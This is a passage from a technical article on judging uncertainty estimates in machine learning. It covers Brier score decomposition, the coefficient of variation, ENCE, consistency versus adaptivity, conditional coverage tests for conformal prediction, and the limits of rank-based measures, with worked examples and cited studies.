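The average half-width of the intervals is a better measure in this respect, since it differs between the constant intervals (4.93) and the correct ones (3.92). But it can still mislead if "calibrated" means only that coverage is right on average. Half-widths of 2.30 for easy inputs and 5.28 for hard ones also cover 95% of values overall, with a smaller average (3.79) than the correct intervals, but they cover 98% of the easy values and only 92% of the hard ones. Maximising sharpness therefore leads to the correct intervals only if they must be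 calibrated for each kind of input separately.

### Resolution and the Brier score

For yes-or-no events, the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way in 1973 to measure calibration and information together. Group the forecasts by their stated probability. The average Brier score then splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the event happened in that group. Despite the name, 0 is the best value. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, and higher is better. The last term, the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, measures how variable the events are and does not depend on the forecasts.

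Suppose it rains on 30% of days. The last term is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster who always states 30% has a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0, and so scores 0.21. Another forecaster knows which half of the days have a 10% chance of rain and which half have a 50% chance, and states those probabilities. The reliability is again 0, but each group's frequency differs from the overall 0.3 by 0.2, so the resolution is 0.2² = 0.04 and the score falls to 0.17.

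Varying the forecasts improves the score only if the frequency of rain varies with them. A third forecaster recognises the same two kinds of day but exaggerates, stating 0% and 60%. The reliability worsens to 0.01, which gives a score of 0.18, still better than that of the perfectly calibrated constant forecast. A fourth tosses a coin each day to choose between 10% and 50%. It rains 30% of the time after either forecast, so the resolution is 0, the reliability is 0.04 and the score is 0.25.

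Proper scores in general can be split in the same way. Resolution is then how much the forecaster's forecasts, after perfect recalibration, improve on the score of the best constant forecast. In the example with easy and hard inputs, the correct uncertainties have a resolution of 0.26 nats under the log score for normal forecasts, as calculated earlier. A constant uncertainty has zero resolution, however well its size matches the errors.

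### The coefficient of variation

Most tests of error bars in machine learning use a simpler measure of information, the coefficient of variation:

Cv = standard deviation of u / mean of u

Levi and colleagues proposed the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) as their main calibration measure. To calculate it, one sorts the predictions into bins by predicted uncertainty. In each bin, one takes the absolute difference between the root mean squared uncertainty and the root mean squared error, and divides it by the root mean squared uncertainty. The ENCE is the average of these values over the bins. A constant uncertainty of the right size has an ENCE of zero, the best possible value, so Levi and colleagues proposed reporting Cv as a secondary measure.

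*Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction* (Scalia, Grambow and colleagues, 2019) uses Cv as a safeguard when comparing dropout, ordinary ensembles and bootstrapping, which trains each member of an ensemble on a different resample of the data. A method could improve its ENCE by making its uncertainties more alike, and a drop in Cv would reveal this. On molecules similar to the training data, bootstrapping had the lowest ENCE for total uncertainty and also the highest Cv, so its better calibration did not come from less variation.

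Gruich and colleagues argue that predicted uncertainties should vary enough across catalysts for a chemist to pick out the most uncertain ones for further study.

Cv also has a direct link to the size of the error bars. If the mean squared uncertainty equals the mean squared error, then

mean of u = root mean squared error / √(1 + Cv²)

Among uncertainties that pass this test for the same predictions, a higher Cv therefore means smaller error bars on average. They are 11% smaller than a constant uncertainty at a Cv of 0.5, 29% smaller at 1 and 55% smaller at 2. If the uncertainties are also correct for each input, replacing them with a constant worsens the log score by roughly Cv² when Cv is small. For the easy and hard inputs, Cv is 0.5, so the estimate is 0.25, close to the exact value of 0.26.

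These links depend on the uncertainties being calibrated. The following table gives five sets of uncertainties for the same easy and hard inputs. The last column shows the loss in log score compared with the correct uncertainties, assuming the forecasts are normal.

| Reported uncertainties | ENCE | Sharpness | Cv | Loss in log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24 for every input | 0 | 2.24 | 0 | 0.26 |
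| 1 for easy, 3 for hard (correct) | 0 | 2.24 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 for easy, 30 for hard | 0.90 | 22.4 | 0.5 | 1.81 |
| 1 or 3 at random | 0.75 | 2.24 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 3 for easy, 1 for hard | 1.33 | 2.24 | 0.5 | 1.78 |

Four of the five sets have a Cv of 0.5, and three of those four are worse than the constant. Levi and colleagues write that Cv should ideally be high, but a high Cv does not by itself show that uncertainties are informative. Random uncertainties, like those of the Cauchy forecaster, also vary widely. In Levi and colleagues' synthetic experiment, the random uncertainties had a Cv of 0.47, the same as the true standard deviations. They measured a lower Cv, 0.26 to 0.40, on road scenes for a network that had learned its uncertainties from a different set of images.

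Scalia and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their results include an example. When they used only the epistemic part of the uncertainty, dropout had the highest Cv of any method, at 0.97. Its ENCE was more than 100 times that of bootstrapping, and dropout was also the worst method at ranking predictions by their errors.

They also point out that Cv does not depend on scale, so multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor leaves it unchanged. This is why uncertainties ten times too large have the same Cv in the table as the correct ones. On the road scenes, correcting the uncertainties this way cut the ENCE from 13–25% to 5–8%, while every Cv stayed the same.

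A few extreme values can dominate Cv. If 99 predictions have an uncertainty of 1 and one has an uncertainty of 100, Cv is about 5, even though nearly all the uncertainties are the same. Something similar may have happened in the tests by Gruich and colleagues. Evidential regression, in which a single network predicts its own uncertainty, had a Cv of 2.13, compared with 0.786 for the ensemble and 0.779 for dropout. But it gave enormous uncertainties to some outliers. Dropout's uncertainties varied most when measured by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values.

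A high Cv also did not make the small uncertainties trustworthy. Gruich and colleagues searched for catalysts with a predicted hydrogen adsorption energy between −0.1 and 0.1 eV and an uncertainty of at most 0.05 eV. Using evidential regression after recalibration, they found 15 such catalysts. Only six of the true values lay within three reported standard deviations of the prediction, a range that should contain nearly all of them.

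Some variation in the predicted uncertainties is also noise. Suppose the predictions of a five-member ensemble are independent draws from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation at every input. The standard deviation calculated from five values still fluctuates from input to input, which produces a Cv of about 0.36. With 15 members, the Cv is about 0.19. A small ensemble can therefore have a sizable Cv even if its uncertainties contain no information about which inputs are harder.

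Published values cover a wide range:

| Source | Predicted quantity | Cv |
|---|---|---|
| Levi and colleagues | Position and size of objects in road scenes | 0.26–0.40 |
| Scalia and colleagues | Formation enthalpies, molecules similar to the training data, total uncertainty | 0.49–0.71 |
| Dai and colleagues, citing Tran and colleagues | Adsorption energies, dropout and ensemble | 0.82–1.06 |
| Gruich and colleagues | Adsorption energies, three methods | 0.78–2.13 |
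| Busk and colleagues | Molecular energies, test molecules from the training dataset | 1.73–2.20 |
| Busk and colleagues | Molecular energies, test molecules from another dataset | 0.56–0.63 |

These values cannot be meaningfully ranked against each other, because the true error sizes vary more in some datasets than in others. They also do not establish a general threshold for a good Cv.

The results of Busk and colleagues are a strong argument for reporting Cv next to a calibration error. They trained ensembles on one collection of molecules and tested them, after recalibration, on the same collection or on a different one. The ENCE was lower on the different collection (0.02 to 0.03) than on the same one (0.05 to 0.07), so by that measure alone the uncertainties were better on the harder task. But Cv was about a third as high there, and the uncertainties were less useful for picking out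 the large errors. In another experiment, adding training data clearly raised Cv while the ENCE hardly changed.

### When Cv is close to zero

A Cv of exactly zero means that the uncertainties are constant, so they can't help in choosing between predictions. Dai and colleagues therefore call such an uncertainty not useful, and Busk and colleagues call it uninformative. Both are right about comparisons between inputs, but a constant of the right size still gives the typical error, which a prediction alone does not.

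A Cv just above zero is less conclusive. Suppose a model's predicted uncertainty is 2.23 for every easy input and 2.25 for every hard one. Its Cv is below 0.005, but the two values separate easy inputs from hard ones perfectly. Multiplying all the uncertainties by the same factor wouldn't help, but a recalibration that adjusts each value separately could turn 2.23 into 1 and 2.25 into 3.

A low Cv also doesn't mean the uncertainties are wrong. Scalia and colleagues note that the true variation may be small in a homogeneous dataset, and Gneiting's ideal forecaster has a Cv of zero because its errors have the same typical size every day. If the true error sizes have a Cv of 0.1, using the best constant uncertainty lowers the expected log-likelihood by only about 0.01 nats per prediction, and the intervals are about 0.5% wider on average than the correct ones.

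Sorting the errors by an input feature can show whether a constant uncertainty is too large for some inputs and too small for others. For example, if molecule size separates the easy inputs from the hard ones, the constant of 2.24 no longer passes. The mean squared z-score is 0.2 for the easy inputs and 1.8 for the hard ones, when it should be 1 for both.

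## The view that uncertainties should be right for each kind of input

A stricter view requires calibration within parts of the test set as well as over the whole of it. Pernot writes the requirement as

Var(Z | A = a) = 1 for every value a

where Z is the z-score and A is either the predicted uncertainty (for consistency) or an input feature (for adaptivity). Pernot observes that studies in chemistry and materials science mostly test consistency. The people who use the predictions need adaptivity more, because they want reliable uncertainties for the particular inputs they work with.

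### One can hold without the other

Suppose a test set contains four equally common kinds of molecule: small or large, each with or without a ring of atoms. The errors average zero. Their standard deviations are 1 for small molecules without a ring, 2 for small molecules with a ring, 3 for large molecules without a ring and 4 for large molecules with a ring. A model that uses only size predicts an uncertainty of 1.58 for every small molecule and 3.54 for every large one, the root mean squared errors for the two sizes.

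These uncertainties are consistent, because the mean squared z-score is 1 at both levels. They are also adaptive with respect to size. But if the tester sorts the molecules by whether they have a ring, the mean squared z-score is 1.44 for those with a ring and 0.56 for those without.

A constant uncertainty is the extreme case because it has only one level. Consistency then means the same as average calibration, so any constant of the right size passes.

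Uncertainties can also be adaptive without being consistent. Suppose every error has a standard deviation of 1, but the model reports 0.80 for samples from one laboratory and 1.51 for samples from another. If each laboratory supplies half of the samples at every molecular mass, the mean squared z-score is 1 at every mass, so the uncertainties are adaptive with respect to mass. Grouping the samples by predicted uncertainty gives mean squared z-scores of 1.56 and 0.44, so the uncertainties are not consistent.

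A tester who could check every combination of input features would find this fault too. If the model computes its uncertainty from the inputs, each level of uncertainty corresponds to a set of these combinations. If the mean squared z-score is 1 for every combination, it is therefore also 1 at every level of uncertainty, which makes full adaptivity the stronger requirement. In practice, testers check only one or two features at a time, so they need both tests.

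### Sorting predictions by their uncertainty

The simplest check of consistency is a plot of each error against its predicted uncertainty u, with guide lines at plus and minus 2u. Roughly 95% of the points should lie between the lines at every value of u. If the spread of the errors is the same at every value of u, the predicted uncertainties are unrelated to the size of the errors. Pernot recommends starting with this plot because it needs neither bins nor an assumed error distribution, but warns against accepting uncertainties as consistent from the plot alone.

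A reliability diagram quantifies the comparison. The tester sorts the predictions by u and divides them into bins, often with equal numbers of predictions. For each bin, the diagram plots the root mean squared error (RMSE) against the root mean squared uncertainty, which many papers call the root mean variance (RMV). If the uncertainties are consistent, the points lie close to the diagonal.

The ENCE of Levi and colleagues reduces the diagram to one number. With N bins,

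ENCE = (1/N) × sum over bins of |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

For example, three bins with RMVs of 1, 2 and 4 and RMSEs of 1.2, 1.8 and 4 have relative gaps of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the ENCE is 0.10.

If the model reports the same uncertainty c everywhere, RMV equals c in every bin. The test points can't be sorted by uncertainty, so each bin is an arbitrary sample of the test set and its RMSE is close to the overall RMSE. If c has the right size, RMV and RMSE differ in each bin only by sampling noise, which depends on the number of bins. For this reason, Pernot does not apply reliability diagrams to constant uncertainties.

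The fault appears when the bins are based on the inputs. In the example with easy and hard inputs, the constant uncertainty of 2.24 has a relative gap of 0.55 for the easy inputs and 0.34 for the hard ones, so the ENCE is 0.45. Pernot points out that the ENCE formula works with any grouping, so it can measure adaptivity as well as consistency.

Pernot prefers to compute the variance of the z-scores in each bin, which keeps each error paired with its own uncertainty. The uncertainties are too large by a factor of one over the square root of that variance. For example, a variance of 0.25 means that they are twice the right size.

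### Pernot's synthetic cases

Pernot built six artificial datasets of 5,000 points to see which faults each test detects. In Case A, the true values follow a quadratic curve, the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation proportional to the true value, and the uncertainties are exactly right. The other cases alter either the uncertainties or the errors.

| Case | Change from Case A | Mean squared error ÷ mean squared uncertainty | Variance of z-scores | Consistent and adaptive? |
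|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.98 | 1.02 | Both |
| B | One average uncertainty, with about 10% random variation | 0.97 | 1.02 | Neither |
| C | The uncertainties of Case A in random order | 0.98 | 53.8 | Neither |
| D | Every uncertainty doubled | 0.25 | 0.26 | Neither |
| E | Errors with heavier tails than the normal | 1.09 | 0.96 | Both |
| F | A constant uncertainty | 1.00 | 1.00 | Consistent; adaptivity unclear |

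In Case C, shuffling the uncertainties leaves both averages in the ratio unchanged, so the ratio stays at 0.98. The mean squared z-score rises because shuffling pairs some very small uncertainties with large errors. When errors and uncertainties are independent, the mean squared z-score is the mean squared error multiplied by the mean of 1/u². If a model reported 1 or 3 at random for the easy and hard inputs, this would be 5 × 0.56, or about 2.8. The uncertainties in Case C span a much wider range, so it reaches 53.8.

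Case B is harder to detect because its uncertainties are nearly constant. It passes both average tests, and only the two end bins of a 15-bin reliability diagram clearly deviate from the diagonal. A model whose uncertainties are one typical error plus a little noise can therefore look almost consistent. Sorting the z-scores by the input feature immediately reveals the problem.

The uncertainties in Case E have the right size everywhere, but they fail coverage tests that assume normal errors. These false alarms disappear when the tests use the correct error distribution.

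Pernot's account of Case F is inconsistent. The summary table lists the case as not adaptive, but the later plots show good adaptivity. Pernot describes the constant uncertainty as the root mean squared uncertainty of Case A. If the errors also came from Case A, the ratio would stay at 0.98 and the constant would fail the test of adaptivity. The reported ratio of 1.00 suggests that Pernot drew new errors of constant size, for which a constant uncertainty is correct. Case F is therefore poor evidence about how a constant uncertainty performs when the true error size varies.

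### A dataset with good consistency and poor adaptivity

Pernot found the same pattern in real predictions. Busk and colleagues had supplied 13,885 predicted atomization energies (the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms), with uncertainties they had already recalibrated. These uncertainties are well calibrated on average, with a mean squared z-score of 0.96.

Pernot divided the predictions into 100 bins and computed a 95% confidence interval for the mean squared z-score in each. If the uncertainties were right everywhere, about 95% of these intervals would contain 1. When the predictions were sorted into bins by predicted uncertainty, 86% of the intervals contained 1, which is slightly too few but shows no strong local fault. Sorting by molecular mass gave only 60%, and sorting by the share of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen gave 62%.

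Most of the failures by mass were below 120 daltons, where the mean squared z-score was around 0.5, so the uncertainties for these lighter molecules were about 1.4 times too large. A chemist who works only with light molecules would trust the predictions too little. The reliability diagram would not show this problem, because mass is only weakly correlated with the predicted uncertainty in this dataset and each uncertainty bin therefore mixes light and heavy molecules.

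### Intervals with the right coverage at each input

For intervals, the counterpart of calibration at each input is conditional coverage. If C(X) is the 90% interval for input X and Y is the true value, it requires

P(Y in C(X) | X = x) = 0.9 for every x

No useful method can guarantee correct coverage at each input for every possible distribution of data. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues credit this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, among others, in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2026). Returning the whole number line 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise would guarantee 90% coverage at each input, but the predictions would be useless. With continuous inputs, any method that offers the guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every input.

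This is because exact inputs never repeat, so however large the dataset, some tiny neighbourhood around the new input contains no data. The outcomes there could be far more scattered than anywhere else, and the guarantee would still have to hold. The theorem doesn't apply to inputs that do repeat, such as membership of a category, because a method can calibrate separately on each category's data.

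Methods that adapt their widths to the input aim for approximate conditional coverage. Three of them build on split conformal prediction, which guarantees coverage only on average:

- Scaled intervals, which Angelopoulos and Bates describe, are the prediction ± q times the predicted error size, with q again taken from the calibration set.
- Group-wise intervals, also called Mondrian, use a separate q for each group of inputs.
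- Conformalized quantile regression trains a model to predict a lower and an upper limit for each input, then moves both limits outwards (or inwards) by the same amount Q.

Boruah (2026), in *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, compared them on 437 steels. Fatigue strength is the stress that a metal can withstand over many load cycles. Boruah aimed for 90% coverage, repeated the experiment on 50 random splits of the data, and sorted the test steels into quarters by predicted strength. The comparison also included a Gaussian process, a statistical model that produces its own intervals.

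| Method | Weakest quarter | Second | Third | Strongest quarter | Mean width (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 97.9% | 97.4% | 96.6% | 75.8% | 97.9 |
| Scaled | 90.7% | 94.0% | 90.1% | 87.2% | 95.0 |
| Group-wise | 92.8% | 93.9% | 91.7% | 93.5% | 106.5 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 90.8% | 98.8% | 97.1% | 81.6% | 200.3 |
| Gaussian process | 97.4% | 94.2% | 89.8% | 73.9% | 72.8 |

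Constant-width intervals covered 91.8% of all the steels but only 75.8% of the strongest, for which engineers have the tightest safety margins. Coverage was lower for these steels because their errors had a standard deviation of 41 MPa, compared with 16 MPa for the rest. The predictions for them were not systematically too high or too low.

Scaled intervals removed most of the shortfall and were slightly narrower on average, so better local coverage doesn't always require wider intervals. To scale them, Boruah trained a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors, using errors on steels left out of the first model's training. Errors on the training data are too small, and a second model trained on them produces intervals of nearly constant width.

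Varying the interval width was not enough by itself. The Gaussian process made intervals for the strongest steels 21% to 40% wider than for the other steels, although its errors on the strongest steels were about 2.7 times as large. Conformalized quantile regression started from poor limits and widened them all by the same amount, which made many intervals needlessly wide and still covered too few of the strongest steels.

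Group-wise intervals had the most even coverage, but each group had only about 22 calibration cases. Boruah attributes the coverage above 90% to these small groups. The effect is probably small, since under the rank argument behind conformal prediction, 22 cases give an expected coverage of 21/23, or 91.3%, and all 87 together give 90.9%. Unstable widths are a clearer drawback. Across the 50 splits, the width for the strongest steels had a standard deviation of 59 MPa, compared with 40 MPa for scaled intervals.

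Correcting the average coverage can make coverage worse in some regions. Dubey, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates*, trained neural networks to replace slow calculations of particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Their network's 68% intervals were too wide at low energies, where most of the data lie, and too narrow at high energies. Conformal calibration corrected the average coverage by shrinking the intervals, which helped at low energies but further reduced coverage at high energies.

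To solve this, they run the exact calculation for 100 new collisions in each of ten energy ranges, compute a separate correction for each range, and interpolate between the corrections. They then apply the usual conformal step to restore the average guarantee. Coverage stayed close to 68% over most of the energy range, until the data became too sparse to judge. The method requires new true values where data are scarce, which the steel study could get only from more laboratory tests.

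### Older tests of conditional coverage

A tester can estimate conditional coverage by dividing the inputs into groups and comparing each group's coverage with the target. This is easy with one or two known features, but with many features it is unclear which groups to use.

Braun and colleagues show the difficulty with artificial data. The data have eight input features, but only the first affects the outcome, which is normally distributed with mean 0. The outcome's standard deviation rises from 0.5 when the first feature is 0 to 2.5 when it is −1 or 1. A constant-width 90% interval extends about 2.4 either side of 0. It covers practically every outcome when the first feature is 0, but only about 66% when it is −1 or 1. The average absolute difference between its coverage and 90% is 9.8 percentage points. For comparison, Braun and colleagues tested the correct intervals, which cover 90%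 of outcomes for every input.

The usual group test clusters similar inputs and averages the coverage gaps of the clusters. On 1,500 test cases, the average gap was 1.6 percentage points for the constant-width intervals and 1.4 for the correct ones. Clustering on eight features mixed inputs with small and large values of the only feature that mattered, so their coverage errors cancelled.

A size-stratified test groups the cases by interval width instead. It is the interval version of a consistency test, and it also fails to detect wrongly constant widths, because equal widths put all the cases in one group. Its gap was 0.4 percentage points for the constant-width intervals, less than the 1.3 for the correct ones.

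The worst-slab test looks for a region where coverage is low. A slab consists of all inputs for which some weighted sum of the features lies between two limits. The test measures coverage in many slabs, each containing at least a set share of the data, and reports the lowest value. This was 74% for the constant-width intervals. It was also low for the correct intervals, at 79%, because some slabs have low coverage by chance and the test picks the lowest. This bias grows with the number of features.

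Choosing the slab on some of the data and measuring its coverage on the rest avoids the bias. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TABRELIBENCH*, report coverage measured this way for prediction models on 81 regression datasets. For several recent models, typical coverage was close to the 90% target both overall and in the worst slab. They caution that these results do not establish conditional coverage, since coverage may be wrong in a region that no slab isolates.

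### Training a classifier to find the misses

Braun and colleagues propose a test called the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT). It treats the search for badly covered inputs as an ordinary prediction problem. For 90% intervals, the steps are:

1. For each test case, record 1 if the interval contains the true value and 0 if it does not.
2. Divide the test cases into five parts. Train a classifier on four of them to predict, from the input features, the probability of a 1, and apply it to the fifth. Repeat this until every case has a prediction from a classifier whose training data did not include it.
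3. Compute the average penalty of these predictions under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Do the same for a constant forecast of 0.9.
4. Subtract the classifier's penalty from the constant's. The difference is the ERT.

If every input has a 90% chance of coverage, no classifier can have a lower expected penalty than a constant forecast of 0.9. A classifier with a lower expected penalty therefore shows that coverage is wrong for some inputs.

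The constant-width intervals cover nearly 100% of the easy inputs and 80% of the hard ones. A forecast of 0.9 for every input has an average Brier score of 0.09. A classifier that separates easy inputs from hard ones predicts 1 and 0.8, and its average score is (0 + 0.16)/2 = 0.08. The ERT is the difference between the two scores, 0.01, which equals the average squared gap between the true coverage and 0.9.

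Braun and colleagues recommend a different scoring rule as the default, which depends only on whether the classifier places the coverage above or below 0.9. With this rule, the ERT estimates the average absolute gap, which is 0.10 in this example. This version needs less data because the classifier doesn't have to predict the exact coverage.

On the data with eight features, this ERT separated the two sets of intervals clearly:

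| Test (1,500 cases) | Value if coverage is right everywhere | Constant-width intervals | Correct intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap over clusters | 0 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Size-stratified gap | 0 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.90 | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| ERT (average absolute gap) | 0 | 0.091 | −0.005 |

The estimate of 0.091 is close to the true gap of 0.098. The small negative value means the classifier did slightly worse than the constant, as expected when there is nothing to find.

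A weak classifier can only make the expected ERT too low. A clearly positive value is therefore good evidence of a fault, but a value near zero may mean either that coverage is right or that the classifier was too weak. The choice of classifier matters a lot. Braun and colleagues compared classifiers on eight real datasets, expressing each one's ERT as a share of the largest ERT obtained with any of them. Averaged over datasets and test sizes, the share was 34% for predicting from clusters and 69% for LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees.

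Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, also train a classifier on hits and misses, but their index is the average absolute gap between its predicted coverage and the target. They report too little and too much coverage separately, which is useful because too little is a safety risk, while too much only makes intervals wider than necessary. Noise in the classifier's predictions adds to the index even when the true coverage is 90% everywhere, so a positive value is weaker evidence of a fault than a positive ERT. Braun and colleagues show that the ERT can also be split into too little and too much coverage.

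### Small groups, many features and the tester's choices

Large bins can hide local faults. Pernot reanalysed published uncertainties for the energies at which atoms diffuse through materials. The largest uncertainties from a linear model looked well calibrated with 10 equally filled bins, but 40 bins showed that those around 2 eV were about twice the right size. Using more bins also produces more false alarms, since about 5 in 100 correct bins fail a 95% test by chance. Pernot therefore compares the share of passing bins to 95% instead of treating each failure as a fault.

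The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of features. Dividing each of 10 features into three ranges creates 59,049 groups. At 100 predictions per group, a complete test would need almost six million predictions. A classifier needs less data because it pools information across similar inputs, but it can't detect a fault in a region with hardly any test cases.

Random groups can't replace well-chosen ones, because each contains easy and hard inputs in about the usual proportions, and averaging then hides a fault that affects only one kind of molecule. If the inputs are images or graphs with no obvious feature to group by, testers often sort by the predicted value, as Boruah did. Pernot warns that this can show faults that aren't there, because the error is the true value minus the prediction and so tends to be related to the prediction. In Case A, for example, the uncertainties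 are correct but look wrong at the smallest predicted values.

Sorting by the true outcome is worse. Braun and colleagues give the example of a correct 90% interval for a normally distributed outcome. If the tester groups all the extreme outcomes together, coverage in that group is zero.

The same problem appears in a medical comparison, the *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026) from the European metrology project QUMPHY. The project's neural networks detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from pulse sensors. For one ensemble, recalibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.074 to 0.050. But the gap rose from 0.013 to 0.182 among recordings without the condition, and from 0.186 to 0.264 among those with it. QUMPHY interprets such results as poor adaptivity.

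But a perfectly calibrated model can have large gaps of this kind. Suppose 30% of recordings show the condition, and a model with no useful information always answers "no" with 70% confidence. It is right 70% of the time, which matches its confidence. Yet its confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.3 on recordings without the condition, where it is always right, and by 0.7 on recordings with the condition, where it is always wrong. A doctor reading the model's output doesn't yet know which group the patient belongs to. A fair test of adaptivity therefore groups recordings only by what the user could know before learning the outcome, such as the patient's age, the type of sensor or the signal quality.

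## The view that uncertainties should rank predictions by risk

Some decisions depend only on the order of the predicted uncertainties, so multiplying every uncertainty by ten would not change them. A laboratory that can measure 100 of 10,000 candidate molecules may pick the 100 with the largest uncertainties, to improve the model where it is weakest. A clinic whose specialist has time for 50 scans a day can send the specialist the 50 with the least certain predictions. A language model can skip the 10% of questions on which its confidence is lowest.

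Which part of the ranking matters depends on the task. Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertain of uncertainties?* that a chemist screening for a few promising molecules needs the small uncertainties to be trustworthy, while one choosing what to measure next relies more on the large ones. Only the epistemic part of the uncertainty is relevant to choosing measurements.

### Rank correlation, AUROC and removal curves

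Spearman's rank correlation replaces each uncertainty and each absolute error with its position in a sorted list, then takes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of positions. It is 1 if the orders agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

For answers that are either right or wrong, the usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose half the questions are easy, and a model answers 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. If it assigns exactly those confidences, its AUROC is 0.74. The AUROC can't reach 1 because the model gets some easy questions wrong and some hard ones right. If the model instead assigned 99% to easy questions and 98% to hard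 ones, it would be badly overconfident but have the same AUROC.

A removal curve, which chemists call a confidence curve, shows how the error of the remaining predictions changes as the tester discards the most uncertain ones. A steadily falling curve means large uncertainties tend to go with large errors. The table gives the rank correlation and one point of the removal curve for the earlier example, where errors have a standard deviation of 1 for easy inputs and 3 for hard ones.

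| Reported uncertainties | Rank correlation with absolute error | Root mean squared error after removing the most uncertain half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for easy, 3 for hard (correct) | 0.51 | 1 |
| 10 for easy, 30 for hard | 0.51 | 1 |
| 2.23 for easy, 2.25 for hard | 0.51 | 1 |
| 2.24 for every input | Undefined | 2.24 on average |
| 1 or 3 at random | 0 | 2.24 |
| 3 for easy, 1 for hard | −0.51 | 3 |

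A constant uncertainty does not rank predictions. Its rank correlation is undefined because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the ranks, which is zero. A constant confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing. The removal curve is flat on average because the tester must discard predictions in an arbitrary order. Pernot does not use removal curves for constant uncertainties. Software that breaks ties by position in the file could even produce a convincing slope if the file were sorted by molecule size.

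These measures treat a constant and random numbers as equally useless, although the constant had a much better log score.

### The ceiling on correlation with the error

The correct uncertainties in the table have a rank correlation of only 0.51 with the absolute errors. A prediction with a large uncertainty can still have a small error, so even correct uncertainties can't rank the errors perfectly. The ordinary correlation between uncertainty and absolute error also has an upper limit, which follows from the error model E = uZ.

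If Z is normal and independent of u, the average of |Z| is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The average absolute error at a given u is therefore 0.80u, which gives

covariance of u and |E| = √(2/π) × variance of u

variance of |E| = mean of u² − (2/π) × (mean of u)²

Squaring the covariance and dividing by both variances gives

correlation² = (2/π) × variance of u / (mean of u² − (2/π) × (mean of u)²)

Now let the uncertainties be log-normal, meaning that ln u has a normal distribution, with standard deviation b. For this distribution, (mean of u)² equals exp(−b²) times the mean of u². Dividing the top and bottom by the mean of u² leaves

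correlation² = (2/π)(1 − exp(−b²)) / (1 − (2/π) exp(−b²))

| b | Highest correlation for correct uncertainties |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| No limit | 0.80 |

When b is 0.3, about two-thirds of the uncertainties lie within a factor of 1.35 of the median. The ceiling also depends on how the errors are distributed. With no limit on b, it would be 0.87 for uniform errors and 0.71 for heavier-tailed Laplace errors.

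Meteorologists recognised this limit in the 1990s. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, trace it to an equation for log-normal spread that Houtekamer published in 1993, and give the limiting correlation as √(2/π). Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, also concluded that spread and skill need not be highly correlated even in a perfect ensemble. They expected a higher correlation where spread varies more from day to day, and found this in operational American forecasts.

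Grimit and Mass put b at 0.3 to 0.5 for real weather ensembles, which implies a ceiling of 0.36 to 0.53. In their simulation of a perfect 50-member ensemble with a b of 0.5, using each forecast's own distribution improved the CRPS of the predicted errors by only 6% over using the pooled errors every time. The gains were largest when the spread was unusually large or small, so a user might reasonably act on the spread only in those cases.

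### Comparing with simulated errors

A raw rank correlation is hard to interpret because its ceiling depends on how much the uncertainties vary. Rasmussen and colleagues simulated uncertainties that were exactly right by drawing one normal error for each of many evenly spaced standard deviations. The rank correlation was 0.55, and it fell to 0.31 when the largest standard deviation was only three times the smallest, which they consider a more realistic range for chemistry.

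Chemists have drawn opposite conclusions from similar correlations. Rasmussen and colleagues cite one group that found correlations of 0.2 to 0.65 and called its uncertainties a useful proxy for the error. They also cite a group that found a correlation of 0.52 and warned against relying on the ranking.

They address this by simulating the rank correlation that correct uncertainties would produce. The tester draws an artificial error for each prediction from a normal distribution with the reported standard deviation, computes the rank correlation, and repeats this about 1,000 times. They tried the method on nine random forests that predicted how readily molecules dissolve in oil rather than water. A random forest averages many decision trees, and the disagreement between trees served as the uncertainty. The forests' rank correlations were 0.10 to 0.14, compared with simulated values of 0.18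 to 0.21.

So the ranking was worse than it should have been, but much closer to its target than to 1. It was still useful, because when Rasmussen and colleagues sorted the 5,000 test molecules by uncertainty into bins of 250, the typical error rose fairly steadily from bin to bin, though only 55% to 69% as fast as the uncertainty.

Removal curves have the same problem. Testers often compare them with an "oracle", the curve produced by discarding the predictions with the largest actual errors first. In the example with easy and hard inputs, discarding half of the predictions in the oracle's order lowers the root mean squared error to 0.59, while discarding half by the correct uncertainties lowers it only to 1. Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, objects that matching the oracle would require every error to equal plus or minus its uncertainty, which is implausible for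 random errors. The oracle also depends only on the errors, so it can't be used to check whether the uncertainties have the right size.

Pernot instead simulates errors from the reported uncertainties and uses the average of their removal curves as the reference, with a band that contains 95% of the simulated curves. He recommends plotting the root mean squared error in its original units, because the reference then doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution, although the width of the band does. A curve below the reference indicates uncertainties that are too large. To get a single number, he adds up the distances between the observed curve and the reference at 100 points and compares the sum with the 95th percentile of the simulated sums.

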